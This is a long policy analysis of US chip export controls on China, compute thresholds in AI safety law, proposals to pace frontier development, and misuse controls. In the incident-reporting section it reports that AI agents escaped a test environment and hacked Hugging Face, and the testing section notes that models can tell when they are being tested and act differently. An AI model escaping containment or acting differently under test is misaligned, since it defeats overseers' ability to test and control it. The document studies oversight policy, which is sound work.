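Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring and put it about eight months behind.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the distance between the best American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". CAISI's evaluation suggests one reason why estimates of the gap differ. DeepSeek's V4 looked about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek reported, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which had never been public. Developers can tune a model for a well-known test, even without meaning to, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

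The newest results are just as mixed. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, claimed that its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models when it came out in July 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that by December K3's successor had matched one closed American model within 93 days, but trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects the gap to grow to as much as nine months because of export controls and an American crackdown on distillation (training a model on a better model's answers).

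How much of this gap is due to chips depends partly on how fast the effective computing power behind the best models grows. Suppose it grows tenfold a year, counting both extra chips and better methods, and Chinese developers know the same methods but have a seventh of the chips. They would then reach each American level about ten months late. Halving their chips again would add only 3.6 months, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the ratio of American to Chinese chips. With fourfold growth, the delay would be 17 months and another halving would add six.

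The tenfold figure is only an illustration, but it gives a sense of how much licences shorten the delay. Adding the 880,000 approved chips to China's 1.9 million would shorten it by about two months, and approving every request would shorten it by more than five.

The real gap is shorter than a sevenfold difference in chips would suggest on either assumption. Distillation and published research let Chinese developers catch up without matching American spending, and their best training runs may not use Chinese chips or data centres. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad. But there is some direct evidence that a shortage of good chips slows developers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using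 Huawei's chips delayed the training of one of DeepSeek's models.

Chips matter more for using AI than for developing it. A developer with half as many chips as a rival may produce a comparable model only a few months later, but it can run only half as many copies. A country whose models are seven months behind in quality could therefore be much further behind in how much work it gets done with AI.

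### From better AI to a stronger military

The case for denial is weakest in its last step, from general AI capacity to military power. BIS named plausible military uses in its reasons for the 2022 controls, which CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* quotes, but it was stating a purpose. The estimates of chips and model gaps don't measure what China's armed forces can do, and no public study seems to have measured this.

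Chip restrictions may do little to weaken a country's army, because the government can give the army chips first. Suppose China's armed forces use 5% of the country's 1.9 million H100-equivalents, or 95,000. If restrictions halved the total, Beijing could still give the army 95,000 and let companies running shopping sites and chatbots absorb the loss. The restriction would badly hurt Chinese companies but barely affect the army, unless military work needed a large share of the country's chips or depended on the same frontier models that companies were struggling to train.

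Much military AI, such as the software a drone uses to recognise vehicles, needs only a small model and a small chip. Armed forces also tend to take years to bring a new system into service, so a seven-month lead in the laboratory may disappear before either side has fielded a system that uses it. When a company publishes a model's weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, any army can get a copy.

Cyberattack is the best counterexample. A model that can break into computers needs no new factory or aircraft, so a lead of a few months is useful immediately. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Attackers can also run thousands of copies of a model at once, which requires chips. The case for denying chips is therefore fairly strong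 for large-scale cyber operations and for analysing huge quantities of intelligence, but much weaker for weapons that carry their own small models.

Licensing probably increases the military lead, but nobody knows whether the effect is large, so any estimate should have a wide range. Given that uncertainty, William Brainard's argument favours adding other tools that work in a different way.

### What chip sales pay for

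Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for years that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". The more familiar half of his case is about revenue. Chip design has high fixed costs, and a company that can sell to more customers has more reason to pay them. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), two law professors who want stricter controls, accept this argument in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*. They note that in 2022 Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm.

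They also cite researchers at the Federal Reserve, who found that the chip controls reduced the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion. A share price reflects all the profits that investors expect in future, so this loss is not an annual cost and can't be compared directly with a year's research spending. The figure also reflects what investors expected when they heard the news. Nvidia's value later rose by far more than $150 billion because of demand from other countries. Nvidia might have been worth even more without the controls, but this rise makes it harder to believe that they left the company short of money for research.

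Jefferies, an investment bank, forecasts that the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's acting chief executive, replied that overall revenue would not suffer because customers were already waiting for newer chips. If she is right, blocking a sale mostly changes who gets the chip, and Nvidia loses only whatever extra the Chinese buyer would have paid.

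Bloomfield and Gordon reply that the point about full factories holds only in the short run. A company planning a chip for 2030 has to estimate the size of its market that year, and it has reason to invest less if that market will be permanently smaller. They support this with a large body of economic research on market size. Their case that a smaller market reduces investment is convincing, but the size of the reduction depends on how long the boom lasts, and it may be small while chipmakers can sell every chip they make.

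Sales under the January 2026 rule give a rough idea of the exchange. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, more than the summer's "minimal" exports suggested. At an illustrative $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, which would add about 4% to China's stock and, on the tenfold assumption, shorten its delay by about a week. If Nvidia spends a tenth of its revenue on research, the sales paid for $240 million of it. The sales argument holds only if that research lengthens the American lead by more than a week, not counting research that Nvidia would have funded anyway by selling the same chips to other buyers.

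### Whether buyers stay dependent

The other argument for selling chips to China is that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. Developers write their programs for a particular chip's software, and switching is tedious. If Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's chips, they will keep using its software, and Huawei will have fewer customers to learn from and less money to invest. The think tank IFP describes how this reasoning could lead Washington to offer stronger chips each time Beijing rejects weaker ones.

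Chinese developers seem to prefer American chips. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, poorly documented and unstable, and expects developers to keep choosing Western chips for training for at least a few years if they can get them. There is also evidence that restrictions helped Huawei. It overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China after Washington restricted the H20. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

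Selling chips to China can make it dependent on American suppliers only if Beijing allows the purchases. Chinese regulators banned purchases of two Nvidia chips with reduced performance, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. They have also kept out most H200s, though several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 each. Washington could offer better terms, but Beijing would still have a reason to refuse, because the sales would create the dependence that Washington wants.

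It is also unclear whether American sales would have reduced Huawei's output. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, a former White House official, argues that Huawei can't catch up and that the controls should stay. Epoch AI's analysis supports him for the next few years. A memory shortage, rather than weak demand, limits Huawei's output, so the company can probably sell every chip it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market. The argument that American sales would hold Huawei back gets stronger after about 2028, when Epoch AI expects memory to be less scarce. By then, the profits Huawei made while Nvidia was absent could matter. But if Nvidia's sales had reduced those profits, state funding could have replaced them, and Beijing has been willing to provide it.

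### How China's responses change the effect

As China replaces restricted technology with its own, a restriction achieves less, and lifting it doesn't reverse the change. In 2025 the United States restricted exports to China of the software that engineers use to design chips, then dropped the restriction a few weeks later. CSIS reports that Beijing moved funding to local software companies while the restriction was in place, and that its sense of urgency outlasted the restriction. CSIS argues more generally that the controls persuaded Chinese companies and institutes that had not been fully committed to self-reliance.

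A chip control that is repeatedly imposed and lifted is worse for both military advantage and commercial strength than a steady control of the same average strictness. China can stockpile chips during each pause, and each new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy domestic products. Exporters get neither steady sales nor a clear signal to look for other markets.

Retaliation is quicker. China added several rare earths to its control list after Trump's tariffs of April 2025, and stopped exporting them in mid-May after the Commerce Department issued guidance on Huawei's chips. It can also affect allies. China restricted exports to Japan in January 2026, and its rare earth shipments there fell by 78% over the next two months. Japanese companies process some of these materials for American arms manufacturers, so a dispute over chips can lead to a shortage of missile parts.

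In the earlier example with invented numbers, a licensing strictness of 3.4 and a research subsidy of 2.4 bring both military lead and industry income to 8. Suppose retaliation now takes 0.5 each from lead and income for every unit of strictness. The old settings then give only 6.3 on both. The government can still reach 8 on both, but it must set both tools at 4, which raises the subsidy by two-thirds. Without a subsidy, retaliation makes both sides of the trade-off worse, and no licensing policy can undo the damage.

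Refineries outside China and stockpiles of rare earths would reduce the harm from retaliation. They would cost money and take years to build, but they would help the armed forces even if the US government never refused another chip licence.

### Tools for the military aim

Controls on chipmaking equipment limit the domestic production that chip licences encourage. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects that it won't be able to make chips denser than a 5-nanometre equivalent until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the process used to make Nvidia's Rubin chips.

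Huawei plans to compensate by using larger packages and, from 2030, stacking layers of logic. Nvidia expects to stack layers two years earlier and with a denser process. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, its output would be only 11% of Nvidia's. The controls on equipment therefore seem to do more to keep China behind than the controls on chips, which Chinese companies can get round by smuggling chips or renting them in data centres.

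These controls have leaked too. A teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, partly the result of stockpiling and smuggling. But in Epoch AI's model, that stockpile runs out in 2026, and the effects of losing a supplier soon become visible at a factory. Equipment controls also cost American industry less than a ban on chips would.

Protecting model weights would also help preserve a military lead, because someone who steals a frontier model's weights gets the result of the training without needing the chips that produced it. Such a theft could erase a seven-month lead within hours. Better security at American laboratories costs chipmakers nothing and has little effect on industry income, which makes it a useful second instrument alongside licensing. It would not stop distillation, because a distiller needs only an ordinary customer's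 access to a model's answers. Companies can look for accounts that send suspiciously many queries, but legitimate businesses may show the same patterns.

Export controls, which are meant to deny technology to rivals, are a clumsy way to protect models. In June 2026 the government used them to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's latest models, then restored it 18 days later. Bloomfield and Gordon recount that the order covered anyone who was not a US person, even people in the United States, so the company in effect had to switch the models off for everybody, including American users.

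Defence procurement addresses the weak last step in the case for denying China chips, which is turning a general lead in AI into military strength. That happens only when somebody buys the systems, tests them and trains soldiers to use them. The Pentagon can pay for that directly, and the result doesn't depend on what China manages to smuggle. China can do the same, so procurement doesn't guarantee a better ratio of American to Chinese military strength. A procurement race would also threaten safety if it led armed forces to skip testing.

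Procurement once gave Washington a good deal of influence over technology companies. NASA and the Defense Department were the only buyers of semiconductors for the first four years of production, and in 1960 the federal government paid for 65% of American research and development. In 2024 it paid for 19%, and it now accounts for less than 1% of sales at companies such as Microsoft and Micron. Bloomfield and Gordon think that Cold War export controls were stable, and today's are not, because companies used to depend on the government that restricted them.

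### Tools for the economic aim

Faster licensing is the cheapest way to help exporters. In a March 2026 CSIS survey, more than half of the semiconductor and information technology companies said licence reviews took over 180 days on average, and 54% had lost business because of delays. Refusing a licence after ten months rather than one does nothing more for security, and an approval that arrives that late may be worthless to the customer. Hiring more licensing officers would therefore raise industry income without loosening any rule.

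If the aim is more American research, subsidies work more directly than sales to China. A full dollar of subsidy can go to research, while only part of a dollar of sales does. Subsidies also don't put chips in foreign data centres. However, companies may use them for research they would have done anyway, so governments often subsidise only spending above a company's previous level.

Policy on electricity and building permits can reduce the cost of refusing a sale. Nvidia loses little when it can't sell a chip in Shenzhen if a customer in Ohio will buy it, but that customer needs a data centre with enough power to run it. If new power lines and substations lag behind chip production, American buyers will stop ordering and exports will matter more. Faster permits would then increase domestic demand and ease the conflict between military advantage and commercial strength. They would also burden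 people who live near the data centres and share the cost of electricity, so the government would be trading one conflict for another, though it could resolve the new one domestically.

Competition law helps a different group of companies. Five American firms own an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute, and Nvidia dominates the sale of the chips. Authorities could act against mergers or exclusive deals that keep prices high or make it hard for smaller developers to get chips. This might lower chipmakers' profits but help their customers. Export licences can't do this. A government that measures commercial strength by Nvidia's revenue would count such action as a loss, so it first has to decide which companies it wants to strengthen.

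### Pairing stricter controls with tax credits

Bloomfield and Gordon propose that Congress pair stricter export controls with tax credits for the industries that lose sales. The credits would make up for the weaker incentive to do research. They would also give companies less reason to lobby against the controls, so the government could keep the rules in place long enough for them to work.

The credit is a well-chosen second instrument in Tinbergen's sense. It would work like the research subsidy in the earlier example, so under Mundell's principle licences would again target military lead and the credit would target industry income.

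Bloomfield and Gordon take seriously the objection that this would be a handout to some of the richest companies in the world. Companies don't normally get paid for obeying the law. They answer that governments know how to design credits that increase research and not just profits. If Jefferies' forecast of $44–62 billion in lost revenue is right, and companies would have spent a tenth of that on research, replacing the research would cost about $4–6 billion a year. Replacing the revenue would cost ten times as much and mostly benefit shareholders.

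Basing the credit on lost sales would also be a mistake because nobody can observe the sales that would have happened, and the company that gets the credit knows most about them. Nvidia might claim for chips that BIS refused to license, but Beijing might not have let Chinese companies buy them, and American customers might have bought them instead. A credit for research spending at companies under the controls would not require an estimate of lost sales.

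The political half of the proposal is weaker. A company that receives a credit would still want to sell to China, so it has a reason to keep lobbying against the controls unless the credit shrinks when they loosen. Congress could write that link into one law that still sets the credit and the controls separately. Otherwise it might pay the credit while BIS kept approving sales, or cut the credit in a tight budget while the controls stayed. Companies that have seen licensing policy reverse several times since 2022 would be slow to believe that either the credit or the controls would last.

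Stricter controls could also bring more retaliation, which a credit for chip companies wouldn't prevent, so Washington would need the stockpiles and refineries as well. The credit also can't keep Chinese developers dependent on American software. A government that insists on that aim has three targets but only two instruments. Beijing has made the aim easier to give up by not letting its companies buy most of the chips that were supposed to create the dependence.

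## Safe development of frontier models: compute thresholds and more direct tools

Export licences can help safe development at home only indirectly, by lengthening the American lead in the hope that developers use the extra time to be careful. Refusing chips to a Chinese company doesn't change how an American laboratory tests its models. Even Dario Amodei, a strong supporter of chip controls and chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, wrote in June 2026 that policies such as chip controls and transparency laws were "not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible".

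### Whether a longer lead makes development safer

The argument that a lead helps safety starts from the fear that an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a pause partly for this reason, but he also wants American companies to slow down. They can do so safely only if the United States is far enough ahead. On this view, chip controls add months to the American lead, and companies can use those months for safety work. In the earlier illustration, where effective computing power grows tenfold a year, halving China's chips added about 3.6 months to its delay. A rule that held back every American developer by 3.6 months would then return the gap to its original size. The slowdown may reduce the lead by less than that, because Chinese developers would have less to learn from if American releases slowed.

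*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting "the best of both worlds" by combining domestic regulation with export controls, limits on remote access, better security for model weights and action against distillation. This follows Mundell's principle because it assigns export licences to the military lead and domestic rules to safety.

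Sceptics reply that nothing obliges a company to use its lead for safety work. A developer's closest competitor is usually another American company. In *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Parekh (2026) relays Amodei's observation that the American laboratories are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. That is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China, but it would be nearly half of a three-month lead over OpenAI, and export licensing cannot lengthen a lead over another American company.

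Trying to stay ahead may also make everyone move faster. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", though he thinks a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that a company can set that example from second place, and that Anthropic's race to the front leads others to race too. The same may be true of countries, since China has a reason to speed up if the US announces that it wants as large a lead as possible. There is little evidence either way, but the White House took steps towards an incident hotline with China in September 2026 while the chip controls were in force, so the controls have not ruled out cooperation on safety.

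A lead seems most likely to help when a rule binds all American frontier developers at once. Chip controls and domestic safety rules may therefore have what del Rio and Howlett call synergy, but only once the domestic rules exist.

### How a compute threshold works

Most existing domestic rules begin with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Lawmakers measure compute in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. For a typical language model, a developer can estimate the total by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) used to process each token (a word or part of a word), and then by the number of tokens in the training data. The six comes from two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters trained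 on 20 trillion tokens thus needs about 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

An inspector can check this figure against the hardware. Nvidia's H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 H100s three months.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine developers began a year later. A developer can try to show that a model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate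 a model below it, for example because of its abilities or number of users.

American states use a figure ten times higher, taken from President Biden's revoked 2023 order. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). There is no federal threshold. Congress could override the state laws, though Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed.

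The example model, trained with 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, would be presumed risky under EU law but would not count as a frontier model under California law. Neither classification is strong evidence of what the model can do. Compute is useful to lawmakers because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test. Officials can use the threshold to decide which models to examine more closely.

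A compute threshold should be judged by how many of the dangerous models it selects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release 200 models a year and five of them could do serious harm. A threshold that selects ten models for testing, including four of the dangerous five, saves testers a great deal of work and misses one dangerous model. If the ten include only one of the dangerous five, testers do the same amount of work but miss four. Officials who only counted the models above the threshold would not notice the difference, because the count is ten in both cases.

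### Why a fixed number ages badly

The American threshold already misses some of the best models. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that outside estimates of the company's training compute had usually been too high. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, notes a later clarification that the operation count includes training after the initial run. The models below the threshold are therefore not frontier models under California's definition, and the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model doesn't apply to them, though Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of its larger models.

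Better methods will widen this gap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, work that needed 10²⁶ operations needs 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. It drops below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. Over the two years, the hardware needed to do the work in three months falls from 32,000 H100s to about 900. Britain's public supercomputer, Isambard-AI, has six times that many chips, and the 2026 American rule on remote rental applies only above roughly 760 H200s, which are about as fast as H100s.

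The sixfold figure may overstate how quickly small projects catch up. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, one technique makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times as efficient. If efficiency at the relevant scale improved only fourfold a year, the requirement after two years would be 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, still under the EU's threshold. If it improved threefold, the requirement would be 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold.

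Whether the erosion matters depends on how much compute dangerous abilities require. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that the methods of 2026 are about three times as efficient, so a developer using them would need about 10²⁶ operations to match it. If only models at that level are dangerous, the American threshold is about right for now, but on these figures it would not stay right for long.

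### Lower thresholds and other triggers

Lawmakers could lower the compute threshold, but to keep covering models of the same ability, they would have to divide it by six every year. After three years, it would fall from 10²⁶ to 4.6 × 10²³ operations. About 150 H100s could perform that many operations in three months, so the law would cover many universities and small companies whose models are not a concern. Regulators would also have to look well beyond the best-known laboratories, because Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most resources probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

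An adjustable threshold at least spares the legislature from passing a new law for each update. The European Commission can amend its own figure. California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. It isn't obvious, however, whether officials should raise or lower the threshold. It should rise as the largest training runs grow if the goal is to examine abilities that nobody has seen before, but fall as methods improve if the goal is to catch every model that reaches a level already known to be dangerous. Using one threshold for both goals overloads it, because they require moving it in opposite directions.

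One remedy is to use two triggers. A relative threshold would select the newest models, for example by covering any training run that uses at least a tenth as much compute as the largest so far. A capability trigger would apply to any model that passes a set level on a test of a skill such as hacking, regardless of its training compute. But somebody would have to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. A short screening test that every developer above a certain size runs for itself would reduce this problem, provided that officials can check the results.

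Another possible trigger is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss generally means a more capable model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in training methods. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss may therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same hidden text, because otherwise a developer could improve its score by training on similar material.

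A trigger based on a developer's size or its spending on AI research stays useful longer than a compute threshold, because the leading companies tend to spend more each year even as individual models get cheaper. It also covers models that a company never releases. California's revenue test works partly this way, although it applies only to companies that have also crossed the compute threshold. Research spending would be a better test than revenue, because a new laboratory can have billions from investors and nothing to sell. Neither test would catch a small team that cheaply copies a dangerous model, but that team is mainly a misuse problem. A law on safe development can reasonably start with the companies that are first to build new abilities.

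### What each direct tool can observe

Once a trigger has selected a model or a company, the policy must specify what happens next. The main options differ in what information they reveal and whom they bind.

| Tool | What it can reveal | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | A model's abilities, and its behaviour under test | Developers of selected models |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Unreleased models, internal use and safety practices | Frontier companies |
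| Incident reporting | Failures that the developer noticed | Developers the law covers |
| Liability | Evidence that emerges in court after harm | Any company at fault |
| Licensing | Whatever the regulator demands before work begins | Anyone who wants to do the licensed work |
| Waiting period before a new model helps build the next | Use of new models in research, if someone checks | Frontier companies |

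Amodei's November plan includes several of these. It would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for risks in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a release, internal use or further training.

Testing is better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't, because a different prompt or tool may reveal an ability the testers missed. Loss of control is especially hard to test for, since models sometimes recognise they are in a test and may behave differently elsewhere. There are also too few testers. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the federal testing centre. California has passed laws to certify independent AI auditors, but their registry doesn't have to be fully working until January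 2029, according to de Boer in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

The White House is moving faster, but with voluntary commitments. In September 2026 AI companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until then auditors have no common standard to apply, and a company can pick an auditor whose methods suit it. Amodei, whose company signed the accord, warns that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects could endanger the public.

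An evaluator who works inside a company can see things that testing before release would miss, such as how staff use a model that may never go on sale. The plan would give evaluators roughly the access of an employee, which Parekh compares to bank supervision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has already let in METR, a non-profit evaluator, which found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows the limits of the arrangement. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

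That is a respectable reason, since publishing the details might worsen the race that the evaluators are there to monitor. But withholding them means that the public has to take METR's word for much of its assessment. A law could require companies to show the full evidence to a regulator who keeps it confidential. It could also stop a company from dismissing an evaluator who reports unwelcome findings, which a voluntary arrangement can't guarantee.

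Incident reports provide evidence that tests don't, because they describe what models did in real use. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way to collect such evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that in the law's first year, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but state officials said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. The likely reason is that the law counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Officials need to hear about near misses like this one. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from the near misses that pilots report.

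Liability doesn't require a compute threshold or a staff of testers. A company that fails to take reasonable care pays for the harm, however small its model. Amodei wants to keep existing liability alongside regulation and to let courts hold a company responsible even if it complied with every rule. Mowshowitz agrees with him that liability alone isn't enough. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It has no financial reason to spend $2 billion to remove the risk, even though doing so would leave society $8 billion better off. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

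When a model's safety is uncertain, a licensing requirement makes the developer wait until it has convinced officials to let it proceed, whereas a power to block models lets the developer proceed until officials can justify stopping it. Licensing is therefore the stronger tool against rare disasters, but it gives officials great power over which companies succeed. Amodei stops short of proposing a general licence and asks for a defined procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

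His critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that it was received coolly outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Trump's adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture". The charge has some force, because established companies can afford compliance more easily than newcomers, but the plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier. Writing about Amodei's September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) worried instead that the industry would end up policing itself, with the leading company setting the pace. Binding law would address much of that concern. Democrats will control Congress from January, but one professor told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed.

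### Limits on using new models to build the next

The newest part of the plan deals with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human involvement. Amodei proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model may help improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. This version exempts safety and security work, so someone has to decide whether, for example, a better method of monitoring models is also a better method of training them.

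*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the idea in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. It finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had hoped that pacing might give an extra year or two. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is harsher about the 14-day wait. Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop rather than slow down.

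A waiting period may be more useful for capping the speed of development than for adding delay. If each generation of models takes 180 days to build, a 60-day wait makes the cycle a third longer. If AI researchers cut the work to 20 days, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long, or somewhat less if the previous model keeps working in the meantime. The rule would therefore slow development most when people had the least time to notice a problem. Fourteen days allows only a brief study of a new model, but Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

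The waiting period also covers models that are still inside the laboratory, which rules on exports or commercial releases do not. This makes it hard to enforce, because a company could break the rule without exporting or releasing anything, and outsiders would need access to its internal systems to find out.

### Checking a slowdown by tracking compute

Compute remains most useful for safe development in such checks. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter doesn't commit the signatories' employers to slowing down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes pacing to mean controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability, and suggests that beginning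 with domestic rules may be better than waiting for an international agreement.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes one such tool. Each company would log everything it runs on its chips, with the chip-hours, user, model and purpose, and would publish the share of its compute that goes to making models more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20% when a company slows down, and 51% of its compute then serves customers. A company couldn't leave work out of the log, because auditors who know how many chips it owns would notice the missing hours. It would have to mislabel the work, for instance as safety research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three figures that outside evaluators should verify, along with how much research AI performs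 and how well people oversee AI agents.

Better algorithms undermine this use of compute less than they undermine a threshold on single training runs. Kaplan considers algorithmic progress the main source of recent gains, but he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need chips to test new methods. A company that gave up most of its research compute would probably progress more slowly even if its final training runs were small.

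Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic scheme wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but they think further safeguards could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, a company with a million H100s could secretly use 60,000 of them, enough for about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in three months. Kaplan says most of the 2026 Claude models needed less. So auditors could confirm that a company had slowed down overall, but they couldn't rule out one secret frontier model. The auditors would also need on-site evaluators and protection for employees who report violations.

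An international pause would be harder to verify. The AI Futures Project's proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, assumed that governments could safely publish advances in algorithms because they would be monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. backslashN fears that Kaplan's figures undermine that assumption, and another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier than the plan supposed and that a pause therefore couldn't last as long. At sixfold progress a year, inspectors who began by looking for 32,000 H100s would be looking for 900 two years later, about one in every 25,000 of the H100-equivalents Nvidia makes in a year. Governments that want a longer pause would also have to slow research on algorithms and keep new methods secret.

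## Preventing misuse: controls on chips, models, users and dangerous materials

A law aimed at the largest developers does little to stop a criminal from using a finished model to hurt people. But before he can harm anyone, he has to obtain a model, get useful help from it, acquire whatever else he needs, act, and reach a victim. The table shows which tools could stop him at each step, for three kinds of misuse.

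| Step | Cyberattack | Biological weapon | Sexual image abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain a model | Restricted release | Restricted release | Ban on "nudification" apps |
| Get help from it | Safeguards, user checks | Safeguards, user checks | Safeguards in image models |
| Acquire materials or access | Software repair, stronger logins | Screening of DNA orders | Almost nothing, since an ordinary photo is enough |
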